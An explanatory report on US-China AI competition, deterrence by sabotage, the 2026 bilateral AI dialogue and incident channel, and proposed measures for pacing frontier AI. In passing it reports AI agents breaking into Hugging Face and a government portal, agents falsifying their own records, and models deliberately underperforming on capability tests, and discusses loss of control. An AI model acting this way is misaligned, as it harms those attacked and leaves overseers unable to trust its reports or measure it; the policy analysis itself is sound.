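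In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but thought a joint pause would be very hard to enforce. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms whose progress raises the chance of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. At some point the danger is high enough that each firm would stop if the other did. If each can see immediately when the other stops, both stop by that point, because a firm that stops knows the other will follow. If they find out too slowly, both may keep racing until disaster.

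Trust matters as much as speed of detection. Here, trust means each firm's belief that its rival is rational and not a type that never stops. With little trust, the firms always race to disaster. With moderate trust, they may stop at once or never, and faster detection can at first make things worse because each firm is tempted to wait and see whether the other stops. Clark concludes in the newsletter *Import AI 468* that rivals need ways to verify both what the other side reports and whether it has really slowed down. Fudenberg and Koh wrote about companies and say only that the model may also apply to countries. If it does, a larger lead is a poor substitute for trust and monitoring, and secrecy that protects the lead may damage both.

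*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a later model in which firms can vary their speed while safety research advances at its own steady pace. The leader may well use its lead for safety, but only if the danger is large enough compared with the profits from racing. In that case, it races some way beyond what safety research can handle, then pauses until either safety or the follower catches up, while the follower races throughout. Holding back a release protects a lead against distillation, but it also makes this restraint harder to sustain, because a firm with hidden internal models can build up an advantage before its rival can respond.

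### Would the US use a larger lead to slow down?

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a developer's lead over its nearest competitor allows it to be cautious. For an American frontier company, that competitor is usually another American company, at most a few months behind. Export controls do not widen that lead, because Anthropic would still be competing with OpenAI and Google even if every Chinese lab shut down.

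*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a model in which firms race once there are enough of them, even if reaching artificial general intelligence is, on balance, bad for them. In the model, spreading the same resources over more firms also shifts effort from safety to speed. So a longer national lead gives companies room to be careful only if a government limits them all or they agree to limit themselves. American companies probably fear one another's success less than the American and Chinese governments fear each other's, which would let a company be more careful with a small lead. Anthropic's six-week delay suggests that a company will give up some of its lead, at least when the amount is small.

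The US may never think its lead is large enough. On a recent trip to Washington, Qian heard several people say that stricter export controls would make the US more comfortable with slowing down. Qian asked how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer, though the implicit answer seemed to be that more is always better.

Qian blames anxiety, which people feed with poor evidence, such as the claim that China has an advantage in data. Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of the text on the web, and much of what Chinese people write sits inside closed apps that competing companies can't read. Labs also now use far more of their compute for post-training, the later stages in which a model learns particular skills. Post-training needs specialised data, which Chinese companies still buy. Better benchmarks won't calm people who believe China has some hidden advantage. Qian fears "get ahead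 first" will become a permanent argument against limiting the speed of AI development.

Some officials do talk this way. In clips played on Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China was "trailing substantially" and that the US had to keep its lead, while Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said the US "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". But officials can want to keep a lead and still be willing to use part of it to slow down, and a few conversations in Washington are weak evidence about what a government would do after a serious accident. Voters might welcome a slowdown. In a February 2026 Pew poll cited in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, 63% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% said too slowly. A government could also answer Qian's question in advance, by stating the lag on private tests at which it would begin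 to slow down.

### Widening the lead with automated research

Qian lists recursive self-improvement among the proposed ways to widen the gap. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) explains that this might work because a small lead in building more capable AI could compound into a much larger one. The same compounding also makes automated research dangerous.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) imagine an AI that does research at 100 times a person's pace and runs as 10,000 copies. If this made research only ten times faster overall, a decade of progress would take a year. They think anyone who ran such a system at full speed with today's safeguards would very probably lose control of it. They also expect officials to take that risk if the alternative is to fall behind a rival.

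Suppose, in the spirit of Fudenberg and Koh's later model, that the US starts seven months ahead of China, with AI that is as capable as safety research can handle, and that safety research moves half as fast as capability research. For each month the US races, it then has to pause for a month to let safety research catch up. Its lead is long enough for that pause if it races for up to seven months. If it races for twelve, China catches up with five months of safety work left to do.

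Now suppose automation doubles the speed of American capability research but leaves safety research and China's pace unchanged. Each month of racing adds a month to the lead but now requires three months of pausing, so the US can race for only three and a half months before the pause it needs is longer than its lead. The lead gets longer but does less for safety. This effect would disappear if automation also doubled the speed of safety research, so the result depends heavily on which kind of research AI speeds up more.

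Slowing China down is a better way to widen the lead than racing ahead. If chip controls halved China's pace, the lead would outlast the pause no matter how long the US had raced. This calculation leaves out what Chinese labs copy from American models and the danger, during the pause, of running systems that safety research has not caught up with. It still favours export controls, Amodei's preferred method.

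### The security dilemma

However, holding China back may provoke it. In what political scientists call a security dilemma, one state's efforts to protect itself make another feel less safe, and the other's response leaves both worse off. American officials might want a lead so that they can slow down safely, but Beijing sees only the chip controls and the larger lead, which would look the same if Washington wanted to dominate China. Beijing would have some reason to suspect this, since in 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to race to artificial general intelligence.

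Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that racing carries three dangers: the other side may win, the race may cause a war, and people may lose control of AI. In their view, China does not yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence, so an American sprint could prompt it to start. AI capabilities are also harder to measure than missile stockpiles, so each government may misjudge the balance of power, and both could enter a crisis expecting to come out ahead. Some analysts worry that advanced AI could find a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, which would let an attacker destroy the rival's ability to retaliate. James Fearon, a political scientist, thinks countermeasures would defeat such attempts. But a government that believed in the threat might still be quick to act in a crisis, especially one over Taiwan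 and its chip factories.

The dilemma is strongest if China could move faster than it does now. If its companies already go as fast as their chips allow, American hostility cannot make them go much faster. But China could pool its companies' computing power and put frontier research first, and its government might do both if it felt threatened. That is a real drawback of chip controls, though nobody has measured how much faster China would go.

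The strongest fear is that the race will end with the leader using decisive AI superiority to destroy another country's sovereignty, which *Demonstrating Restraint* calls "trampling." A government that expected this might accept a risk of nuclear war to prevent it.

### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think a state that is falling badly behind would act before then. Superintelligence would threaten its survival whether a rival had sole control of it or lost control of it. Other governments would therefore sabotage any project that came too close. They could begin with spying, then have hackers or insiders quietly spoil training runs, then openly attack the cooling or power supply of data centres, and as a last resort fire missiles at them. Expecting this, no government would make an all-out attempt at monopoly. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual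 Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

If *Superintelligence Strategy* is right, a very large American lead would defeat its own purpose. The paper rejects a Manhattan Project for AI because satellites would spot the site and China would act against it before it was finished. It does not oppose competition short of a monopoly, and it recommends that the US make more of its own chips. To keep the standoff stable, it also recommends that governments make clear which acts would bring which response, build data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them.

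In a nuclear standoff, a country that is attacked can retaliate, so waiting is fairly safe. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the follower in a race to artificial general intelligence would be too weak to retaliate once the leader succeeded, and would also suffer if the leader lost control. MAIM tries to fill this gap with a threat to act before the leader finishes, which makes timing crucial.

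A government might not recognise when a rival's automated AI research warrants a confrontation. Hendrycks and colleagues write that states need only recognise the situation they are in, but Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. From outside, a data centre running automated research looks much like one serving customers. Research may also speed up so gradually that no single month's progress seems worth a confrontation.

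Sabotage may also not work. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would be enough, and find it hard to imagine the US or China going to war with a nuclear power over activity that seems harmless. They cite, among others, the RAND researchers Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash, and Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney's essay "Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work". Bombing a data centre leaves the researchers' ideas intact, along with any copies of the model's weights stored elsewhere. Rendall and colleagues accept, however, that a government might risk war if it could see that its rival's AI was improving itself explosively, as the US risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba.

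Better security would make the standoff more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that if AI projects became very hard to hack, missile strikes would be the only threat left. Yet American companies need better security to stop Chinese spies from stealing their models, and the same measures also keep out saboteurs. Protecting the American lead properly therefore weakens the milder forms of deterrence that MAIM relies on.

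### The case for a democratic lead

Supporters of a lead can accept much of this and still think the alternative is worse. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a lead in 2024. He expected superintelligence to give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage, and wrote that "the free world's very survival will be at stake" (as quoted in *Against racing to AGI*). He called hopes for a safety treaty fanciful.

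The case for seeking a larger lead rests on how bad it would be to lose. Hendrycks and colleagues, who oppose a bid for an AI monopoly, warn that a state with one could use AI surveillance to make a totalitarian government permanent. Courts, elections and a free press could at least restrain an American government with that power, while the Chinese Communist Party faces no such limits at home. A lead would also give the US a fallback if talks fail or China cheats.

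In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, this view holds that enmity is high for good reasons and that diplomacy won't reduce it much, which leaves only the lead to change. At an enmity of 1, raising the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 cuts the chance of disaster from 80% to 60%, a worthwhile reduction.

The argument for a US lead is strongest as a reason to keep China from taking the lead. It is weaker as a reason to widen the lead as fast as possible, because a lead doesn't protect democracy if the leading country loses control of its AI. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. An AI race could push officials to accept a risk of catastrophe above 10%. Someone who thinks rule by an authoritarian superintelligence is nearly as bad as extinction can defend taking that risk, but only if slowing down would make such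 rule much more likely. A short slowdown probably wouldn't make it much more likely if the US had a lead of several months.

### Does a lead help in negotiations?

A country with a large lead can wait with less risk of being overtaken, and it has more to offer its rivals in a deal. Emery-Xu and colleagues point to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries agreed not to build nuclear weapons in return for help with peaceful nuclear technology. Many of these countries were so far behind that racing would have been futile, and they knew it. Argentina and Brazil had the technical means to build a bomb and still chose not to race. By this logic, the further ahead the US is, the more reason China has to accept an agreement.

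But China is a much closer rival in AI than Argentina was in nuclear weapons. The nuclear history that Hendrycks and colleagues tell suggests a different lesson for superpowers. The US first tried to keep a monopoly but ended up in a standoff with the Soviet Union, and the two signed the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences only once each could destroy the other. A freeze signed today would fix China in second place. North Korea was far behind but hostile enough to build the bomb anyway.

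How China's leaders would see a freeze depends on what they expect without one. If they think an American lead will compound, a freeze would benefit them by stopping the gap from growing. If they think Chinese-made chips will close the gap in the 2030s, a freeze would take away their chance to catch up, and Beijing can also wait. The terms matter too, because a limit on frontier research alone would leave China free to put existing models into factories and hospitals, which is what its policymakers mostly want.

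A larger lead could also make the US too confident to bargain. A government that expects to win has little reason to accept limits on itself, so the US may lose interest in using the leverage its lead provides. If it uses most of that lead to slow down unilaterally, it will have less to offer when talks begin, though the slowdown might persuade Beijing that the US wants safety more than dominance.

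## What have Washington and Beijing said and agreed?

By early December 2026 the US and Chinese governments had agreed to hold talks about AI risk and to set up a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. They had not agreed to slow any research, and President Trump had ruled that out for the US.

Unofficial contact came before government talks, with Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) and the Brookings Institution working together since October 2019, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). The two governments first held talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes that meeting as "setting up the table". Even that went badly, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can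 cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. The US sent technical experts, China sent political and foreign-policy officials, and the conversation drifted from AI risks to politics and trade. In November 2024 President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, but little else followed before 2026.

### The summits in Beijing and Washington

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, when Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos from the public had drawn attention to AI hacking. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a "protocol" on AI, in particular to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed the plan in broader terms, saying that the presidents had agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue and that the two countries should promote AI's development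 and governance together, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua CISS, suggested that the talks would go better if the governments discussed chip exports in separate meetings.

The first round of AI talks took place in September as part of the regular trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng chaired it, and they agreed to create the incident channel and to meet again before the end of the year. Both men have direct access to their presidents, and the trade talks give them regular occasions to meet. But neither is an AI specialist, so much depends on whom they bring with them. Disputes over tariffs, rare earths and chips could also disrupt the AI talks.

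Xi then visited Washington for three days, ending on 25 September. The White House said the two countries had established a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to discuss risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and agreed to set up a communication channel for incidents (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026)). The Chinese foreign ministry's text is almost the same. China's readout added that the two armed forces would sign a memorandum on crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The memorandum could matter as much as the AI channel if one country's runaway agents broke into the other's military networks.

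The US and Chinese accounts use different names for AI. Trump thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake, and the White House said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead. China's readout kept "AI", and its foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. The Trump administration now uses the new term for all AI, so the Super Intelligence Dialogue is not specifically about superintelligence in the usual sense.

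### The round due in November

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the next round to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement "firmly in command of this technology" (ChinaTechNews, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He had earlier mentioned uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state actors as possible topics (Yeni Şafak, *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*).

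Chinese state media published a more detailed agenda, though it may not be the government's. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from Yuyuan Tantian, a social-media account linked to China's state broadcaster, reported that a Chinese negotiator had said the details were left until November for lack of time. It proposed that the two governments first define "major risk" and "serious loss of control" and grade risks by severity, then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what would happen if one side failed to report. It also called for more countries to have a say.

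It is unclear whether the round of talks took place. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, in the Taiwanese newspaper UDN, reported that the two sides had confirmed it for 27 November. On 24 November, a caption in Caixin's opinion piece *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still listed it as due that month. Neither government appears to have published an account of a meeting or announced a result since, and the channel still has no public definition of an incident.

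The next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, where Trump and Xi will meet for the fourth time this year, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026). The trade truce expires less than four weeks later. American agencies have warned companies that they could lose their assets in China under new Chinese rules if they comply with US export controls.

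### Shenzhen and military AI

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". He also said they had not discussed Jensen Huang, whose sudden resignation from Nvidia shortly before the summit had drawn attention to alleged chip smuggling.

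No written statement released after the talks includes the military agreement, according to *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, a report by VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. The Chinese account is vaguer. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent AI security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control" (quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). This account describes a proposal by Xi and does not mention armed forces, whereas Bessent described something both men had accepted.

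Bessent's wording also leaves much open. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a person would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. If approving the operation were enough, an army could still use weapons that choose their own targets. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, fears that commanders under wartime pressure will simply follow the machine's recommendations, in which case people could have little real control even if they were involved in every decision. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work in practice.

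The 2024 nuclear pledge covered much less than the Shenzhen understanding, but both governments put it in writing. Even if the Shenzhen understanding were written down, it would limit only how militaries use AI, so a country could comply and still automate its AI research as fast as it liked.

### Washington's position

Trump rejected pacing the day after Xi's state visit ended, telling reporters that the US "is not going to be putting on brakes". He said that China wanted to stop American progress and that the US led by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", adding that some people thought it was two. He concluded that a country in the lead should not "open it up" to its rival. Even his lowest figure is well above Epoch AI's average of seven months. If Trump were right, the US could slow down for longer than anyone in his administration has proposed without losing its lead.

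At the Shenzhen summit, Trump said the US opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Afterwards he sounded a little more willing to accept limits. He told a Fox News correspondent that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not if they would destroy "trillions of dollars of value". He also announced "joint guardrails", without describing them, and said at the same press conference that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*).

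Bessent treats the race and the talks as separate. He told CNBC that the US must stay ahead because Chinese models are dangerous and the best defence against them is for American labs to stay at the frontier. He wrongly claimed that any AI-based attack comes from Chinese models; OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July and got into an Australian government portal. On 30 September, five days after Xi's visit ended, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the armed forces' use of AI and drones.

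Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks Trump's belief that the US is ahead gives him more leeway to approve AI safety talks with China, but Chan considers an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" (The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). The evidence so far fits both remarks, since the administration has agreed to exchange information but has refused anything that would slow American companies.

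Some members of Congress want far more. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative, called for Congress to urgently pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. She was responding to a November essay by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence 1,000 times more capable than they are. Senator Mark Kelly, also a Democrat, introduced two bills in June to preserve human judgement in military uses of AI, but neither has passed. The companies that would have to slow down are also more open to the idea than the president is. Several backed Amodei's call in September, though most would want their competitors bound too.

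### Beijing's position

Chinese officials rarely express alarm about AI in public, but they talk about control more readily than Trump does. During his visit to Washington, Xi said AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity (CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*). On 28 September Guo said China was willing to keep talking to the US through the new dialogue, but that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)).

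In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, which China offered to host in Shanghai. Beijing presented it largely as a way to share AI with poorer countries and coordinate rules. This preference for wide membership could complicate an agreement on pacing, which needs to bind only companies in a handful of countries. But other countries, which China has courted for years, might see an agreement between two powers to hold back a technology as a cartel.

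Beijing also links AI safety to chips. A *China Daily* editorial of 12 November, *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), accused the US of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation on AI while restricting advanced technology exports to China. It still favoured dialogue, and asked both countries to put cooperation first and keep competition within limits.

A Chinese expert quoted by the newsletter aisafetychina set out terms on which China might cooperate. Exchanges of information such as incident reports and model-testing methods would have to be mutual, and China would refuse to join compliance frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US". Talks would be limited to high-risk matters, such as cyberattacks, AI in nuclear command and loss of control over autonomous systems. The expert also worried that governments would use safety as an excuse to treat ordinary civilian AI as a security threat.

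None of this, including Yuyuan Tantian's agenda and the expert's terms, covers the speed of research. Part of the reason may be that Beijing has not worked out what it wants. A commentary from Tsinghua CISS complained that the Chinese side had put forward no clear public agenda, which let the US shape much of the discussion. China also has an obvious reason not to raise the subject, since it is behind.

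China's domestic rules leave the same gap. Its binding 2023 measures on generative AI require companies to pass a security assessment before offering certain services to the public. They do not apply to models that a company develops and uses without offering them to the public, so a lab could use an unreleased model to build its successor without being subject to them. In 2024 a Chinese standards committee issued the first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which warned that AI might one day copy itself, acquire resources and try to seize control from people. Version 3.0 mentions both self-improvement and loss of control, but the framework is guidance and carries no penalties.

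Outsiders don't know how seriously China's leaders take superintelligence. Their policies favour wide use of AI over frontier research, and the foreign ministry avoided endorsing Trump's new term. Chinese companies have been bolder. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that human-level AI was only a starting point and the ultimate goal was a superintelligence that could improve itself. On 27 November Xiao Lei, the board secretary of Zhipu, predicted that Chinese models would break through within 24 months and might even overtake foreign ones (etnet's *中國大模型相對美國機會更多，於未來兩年突圍* (2026)).

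Both executives have reason to sound optimistic to investors, but a government whose companies expect to catch up within two years will be slow to accept a limit now. If China's leaders do see AI as a tool for industry, they have less reason to race to superintelligence, but also less reason to think anyone needs to slow down.

### What an incident channel would need

The channel is the most concrete thing the two governments have agreed on. Its value depends on who staffs it and what happens after an alert, and as of 17 November the governments had announced neither (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)).

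A government can't share information about AI incidents that its companies haven't reported to it. Paul Triolo, who advises businesses on China and technology policy, told VOA that each country would first need a domestic system requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. The US has no such federal law. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, which is much too slow for a hotline. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that his state could try out cooperation with China while Washington moved more slowly. Since late 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours. This rule would probably cover a break-in by AI agents, but perhaps not a model that misbehaved inside the lab.

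The governments would also have to agree on a threshold for reporting incidents. Earlier talks dealt with incidents that reach the level of national security, according to Infostart's *Az Egyesült Államok és Kína közvetlen kommunikációs csatornát hoz létre MI-incidensekre* (2026), but people interpret that phrase differently. Triolo thinks a likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to computer systems in either country. By that standard, the US would have had to tell China about the attack on Hugging Face, an American company. Chan expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face attack probably would not have met that threshold. The break-in at the Australian portal might not have met either one, though both governments would surely have wanted to know about it.

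A channel for alerts between the two governments needs competent people at each end. Triolo suggests technical staff in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulators. Melanie Sisson of Brookings thinks the two presidents should be alerted quickly if an incident affects nuclear command systems or similarly important infrastructure.

The person who receives an alert must also have some reason to believe it. Christopher LaRoche noted in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that if one country's AI agents got into the other's sensitive infrastructure, it is unclear how the first country's government would show that the attack was not deliberate. A government that had ordered the attack would also call it an accident. To convince the other side, the sender would probably have to share records of what the agents did. Those records may be unreliable, since some of OpenAI's agents falsified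 theirs in July. Sharing them would also let a rival see what the model could do and which defences had failed. Triolo thinks the channel's survival in a crisis depends on how well it protects such information.

If the two governments solved these problems, the channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. It would also create a record of cases, which Yuyuan Tantian argues governments need in order to learn how such risks develop. Regular contact might increase trust too. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two racing firms, trust can determine whether the firms stop in time.

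None of that would slow research. A company that automated all its AI research without an accident would have nothing to report, and neither government would learn from the channel how fast the other's labs were moving. The exchange on testing that Bessent expects concerns models about to be released, but a lab can use a model to help build the next one months before then. Gilad Abiri, a legal scholar, suggested in Caixin that the talks should next address what developers must do before they release a system. That would go further than sharing methods, but would still not cover what happens inside the lab.

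Several American specialists would be satisfied with less for now. Sam Bresnick of CSET thinks the realistic goal is for each country to explain how it sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship allows. He thinks the US is ahead, but China is near enough to believe it can catch up.

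## What kinds of agreement on pacing have been proposed?

Neither the US nor the Chinese government has proposed slowing AI research, so the detailed proposals come from think tanks, forecasters and AI companies. They range from the two governments only writing common guidelines to the whole world stopping work on more capable AI, perhaps for decades. Stricter limits would require each country to disclose more to its rival, and would require more countries to join.

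### Common guidelines and matching rules

IFP would start with the dialogue that Trump and Xi set up in September. It wants the two governments to write common guidelines for managing the risks of automated AI research. They would also discuss which monitoring tools each would accept, and whether their own inspectors or a third party would use them. American and Chinese companies signed a common text, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at a summit in Seoul in 2024.

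IFP proposes involving other countries through their AI institutes, the government bodies that test models, such as CAISI in the US. Nine countries, including Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Kenya, belong to a network of these institutes, as does the European Union. China doesn't belong, but IFP wants the members to work with China's institute too.

Guidelines don't limit anything by themselves, but they give both sides a common vocabulary that a later agreement would need. In exchange, each side reveals a little about how it tests models. A country keeps the economic and military gains from its own automated research but shares the danger with everyone else. IFP accepts that each government would therefore be tempted to say it was managing the risks without doing so. It proposes developing ways to check compliance alongside the guidelines.

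A country could also limit its own companies and invite its rival to copy the rules. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, now thinks the US should do this first, according to an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). His group's July plan put the deal with China first. The AI Futures Project suggests the US could tighten its rules if China adopted similar ones and loosen them if China sped up.

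China already assesses some public AI services, so it would need few new rules to match American requirements for testing before release. Amodei's waiting period would be harder to match because it applies to models inside the lab, and China's rules don't cover those.

The main objection is that China might not match a US slowdown, and the US would have given up part of its lead for nothing. Kokotajlo replies that Chinese progress depends so much on American progress that slowing one slows the other. If he is right, the US would lose less of its lead than it seems to, but would still lose some.

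### Thresholds that trigger a slowdown

An agreement could instead leave research alone until something specific happens, as in IFP's version of pacing, which redirects a company's resources only after it crosses a threshold. IFP gives four examples of thresholds, purely as illustrations:

- an AI system finds an efficient way to break a widely used encryption system;
- an AI system designs a biological weapon that someone could make cheaply with equipment on open sale;
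- misaligned AI does more than a set amount of harm;
- benchmark scores rise faster than a set speed.

Neither country gives anything up until one of its companies crosses a threshold. People who doubt that automation will speed up AI progress much can therefore sign the same agreement as people who fear it will, because the doubters expect to give up nothing.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, argue that an agreement shouldn't wait for a trigger, because nobody can reliably predict when a model will acquire a dangerous ability, and because once such a model exists, the agreement has to control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who trains a new one. A threshold can meet this objection only if it gives an early warning. Of IFP's four example thresholds, only the speed of improvement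 gives one, and it is the hardest to measure.

### What a limit could measure

The usual measure is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Outsiders can estimate it from how many chips a company has and how long it ran them. But Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that laws based on compute assume companies improve models mainly by making pretraining bigger, just as they were turning to other methods. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, teaching a model to reason probably adds more capability per unit of compute than pretraining does. A developer can therefore stay under a limit by pretraining a smaller model and putting more effort into the later stages of training.

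A compute limit of 10²⁶ operations would not have stopped most of the Claude models released in 2026. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic disclosed in December that these models, including some that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and many took far fewer (机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026)).

Compute limits also go out of date. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability level falls threefold each year. At that rate, a developer could stay under a limit four years after it was set and still build a model that would have taken 81 times as much compute when the limit was set. IFP thinks the compute needed for pretraining may be falling at least tenfold a year, in which case an 81-fold reduction would take about two years.

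Since automated research is the main worry, an agreement could cap the share of AI research done by AI. Companies measure that share in incompatible ways, Anthropic by lines of code and OpenAI by workdays. A company could also stay within the cap by having an employee sign off on experiments that a model had designed. The AI Futures Project would instead limit which models may help with research, by their age or by their score on a capability index. Auditors would have to decide which uses of a model count as AI research. If the rule exempted safety work, companies could disguise other research as safety work. The group would drop the exemption if it proved too easy to abuse.

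Limiting how much AI speeds up research is no easier. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that the estimated speedup at Anthropic rose from at least 1.5 times to about 1.9 times in six weeks. It gives METR's overall conclusion as roughly a doubling, with a range from about 1.3 to 3 times, so nobody could say with confidence whether Anthropic had passed a twofold limit.

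Capability is closest to what people worry about, but tests of it are imprecise. METR estimates the length of tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take humans. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reported that METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so few tasks remained that could show the limit of its ability. If an agreement had set a limit of 24 hours, the test could not have settled whether the model had passed it.

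Companies could also train their models to do badly on the tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could detect this by training the models further on the tested tasks, which should bring out any hidden skills, and by having AI systems search the companies' research for signs of deliberate underperformance.

### OpenAI's perplexity proposal and Anthropic's reply

Pachocki proposed another yardstick on 22 November in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how well a pretrained model predicts the next token in text it has not seen. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, called pretraining loss, and a lower loss means better predictions.

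GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test set, and GPT-4 about 0.91. The model that began solving major open problems in mathematics had about 0.76. If these losses use natural logarithms, as is standard, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 37%, and the model that solved the mathematics problems gave it about 47%.

Pachocki proposed that developers agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross it until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One possible milestone is a replacement for reading a model's written reasoning. He argues that new abilities have kept appearing as loss has fallen, although nobody knew beforehand which would appear at which value. He expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI has tracked loss since its early models, whereas benchmarks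 stop being useful within a few years.

On 30 November OpenAI set out broader principles in *People must remain in control of the future*. The company wants limits on how smart AI may become relative to people, and these limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. For the first threshold, the test would be whether people can still monitor the models. OpenAI complained that it had paused training of its most capable models in September, putting itself at a real competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether other labs held themselves to similar standards.

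Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded to OpenAI's proposal on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but he described three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. The main one is that loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. The table gives his comparison of four OpenAI models, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议*. The scores come from Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's capability index.

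| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

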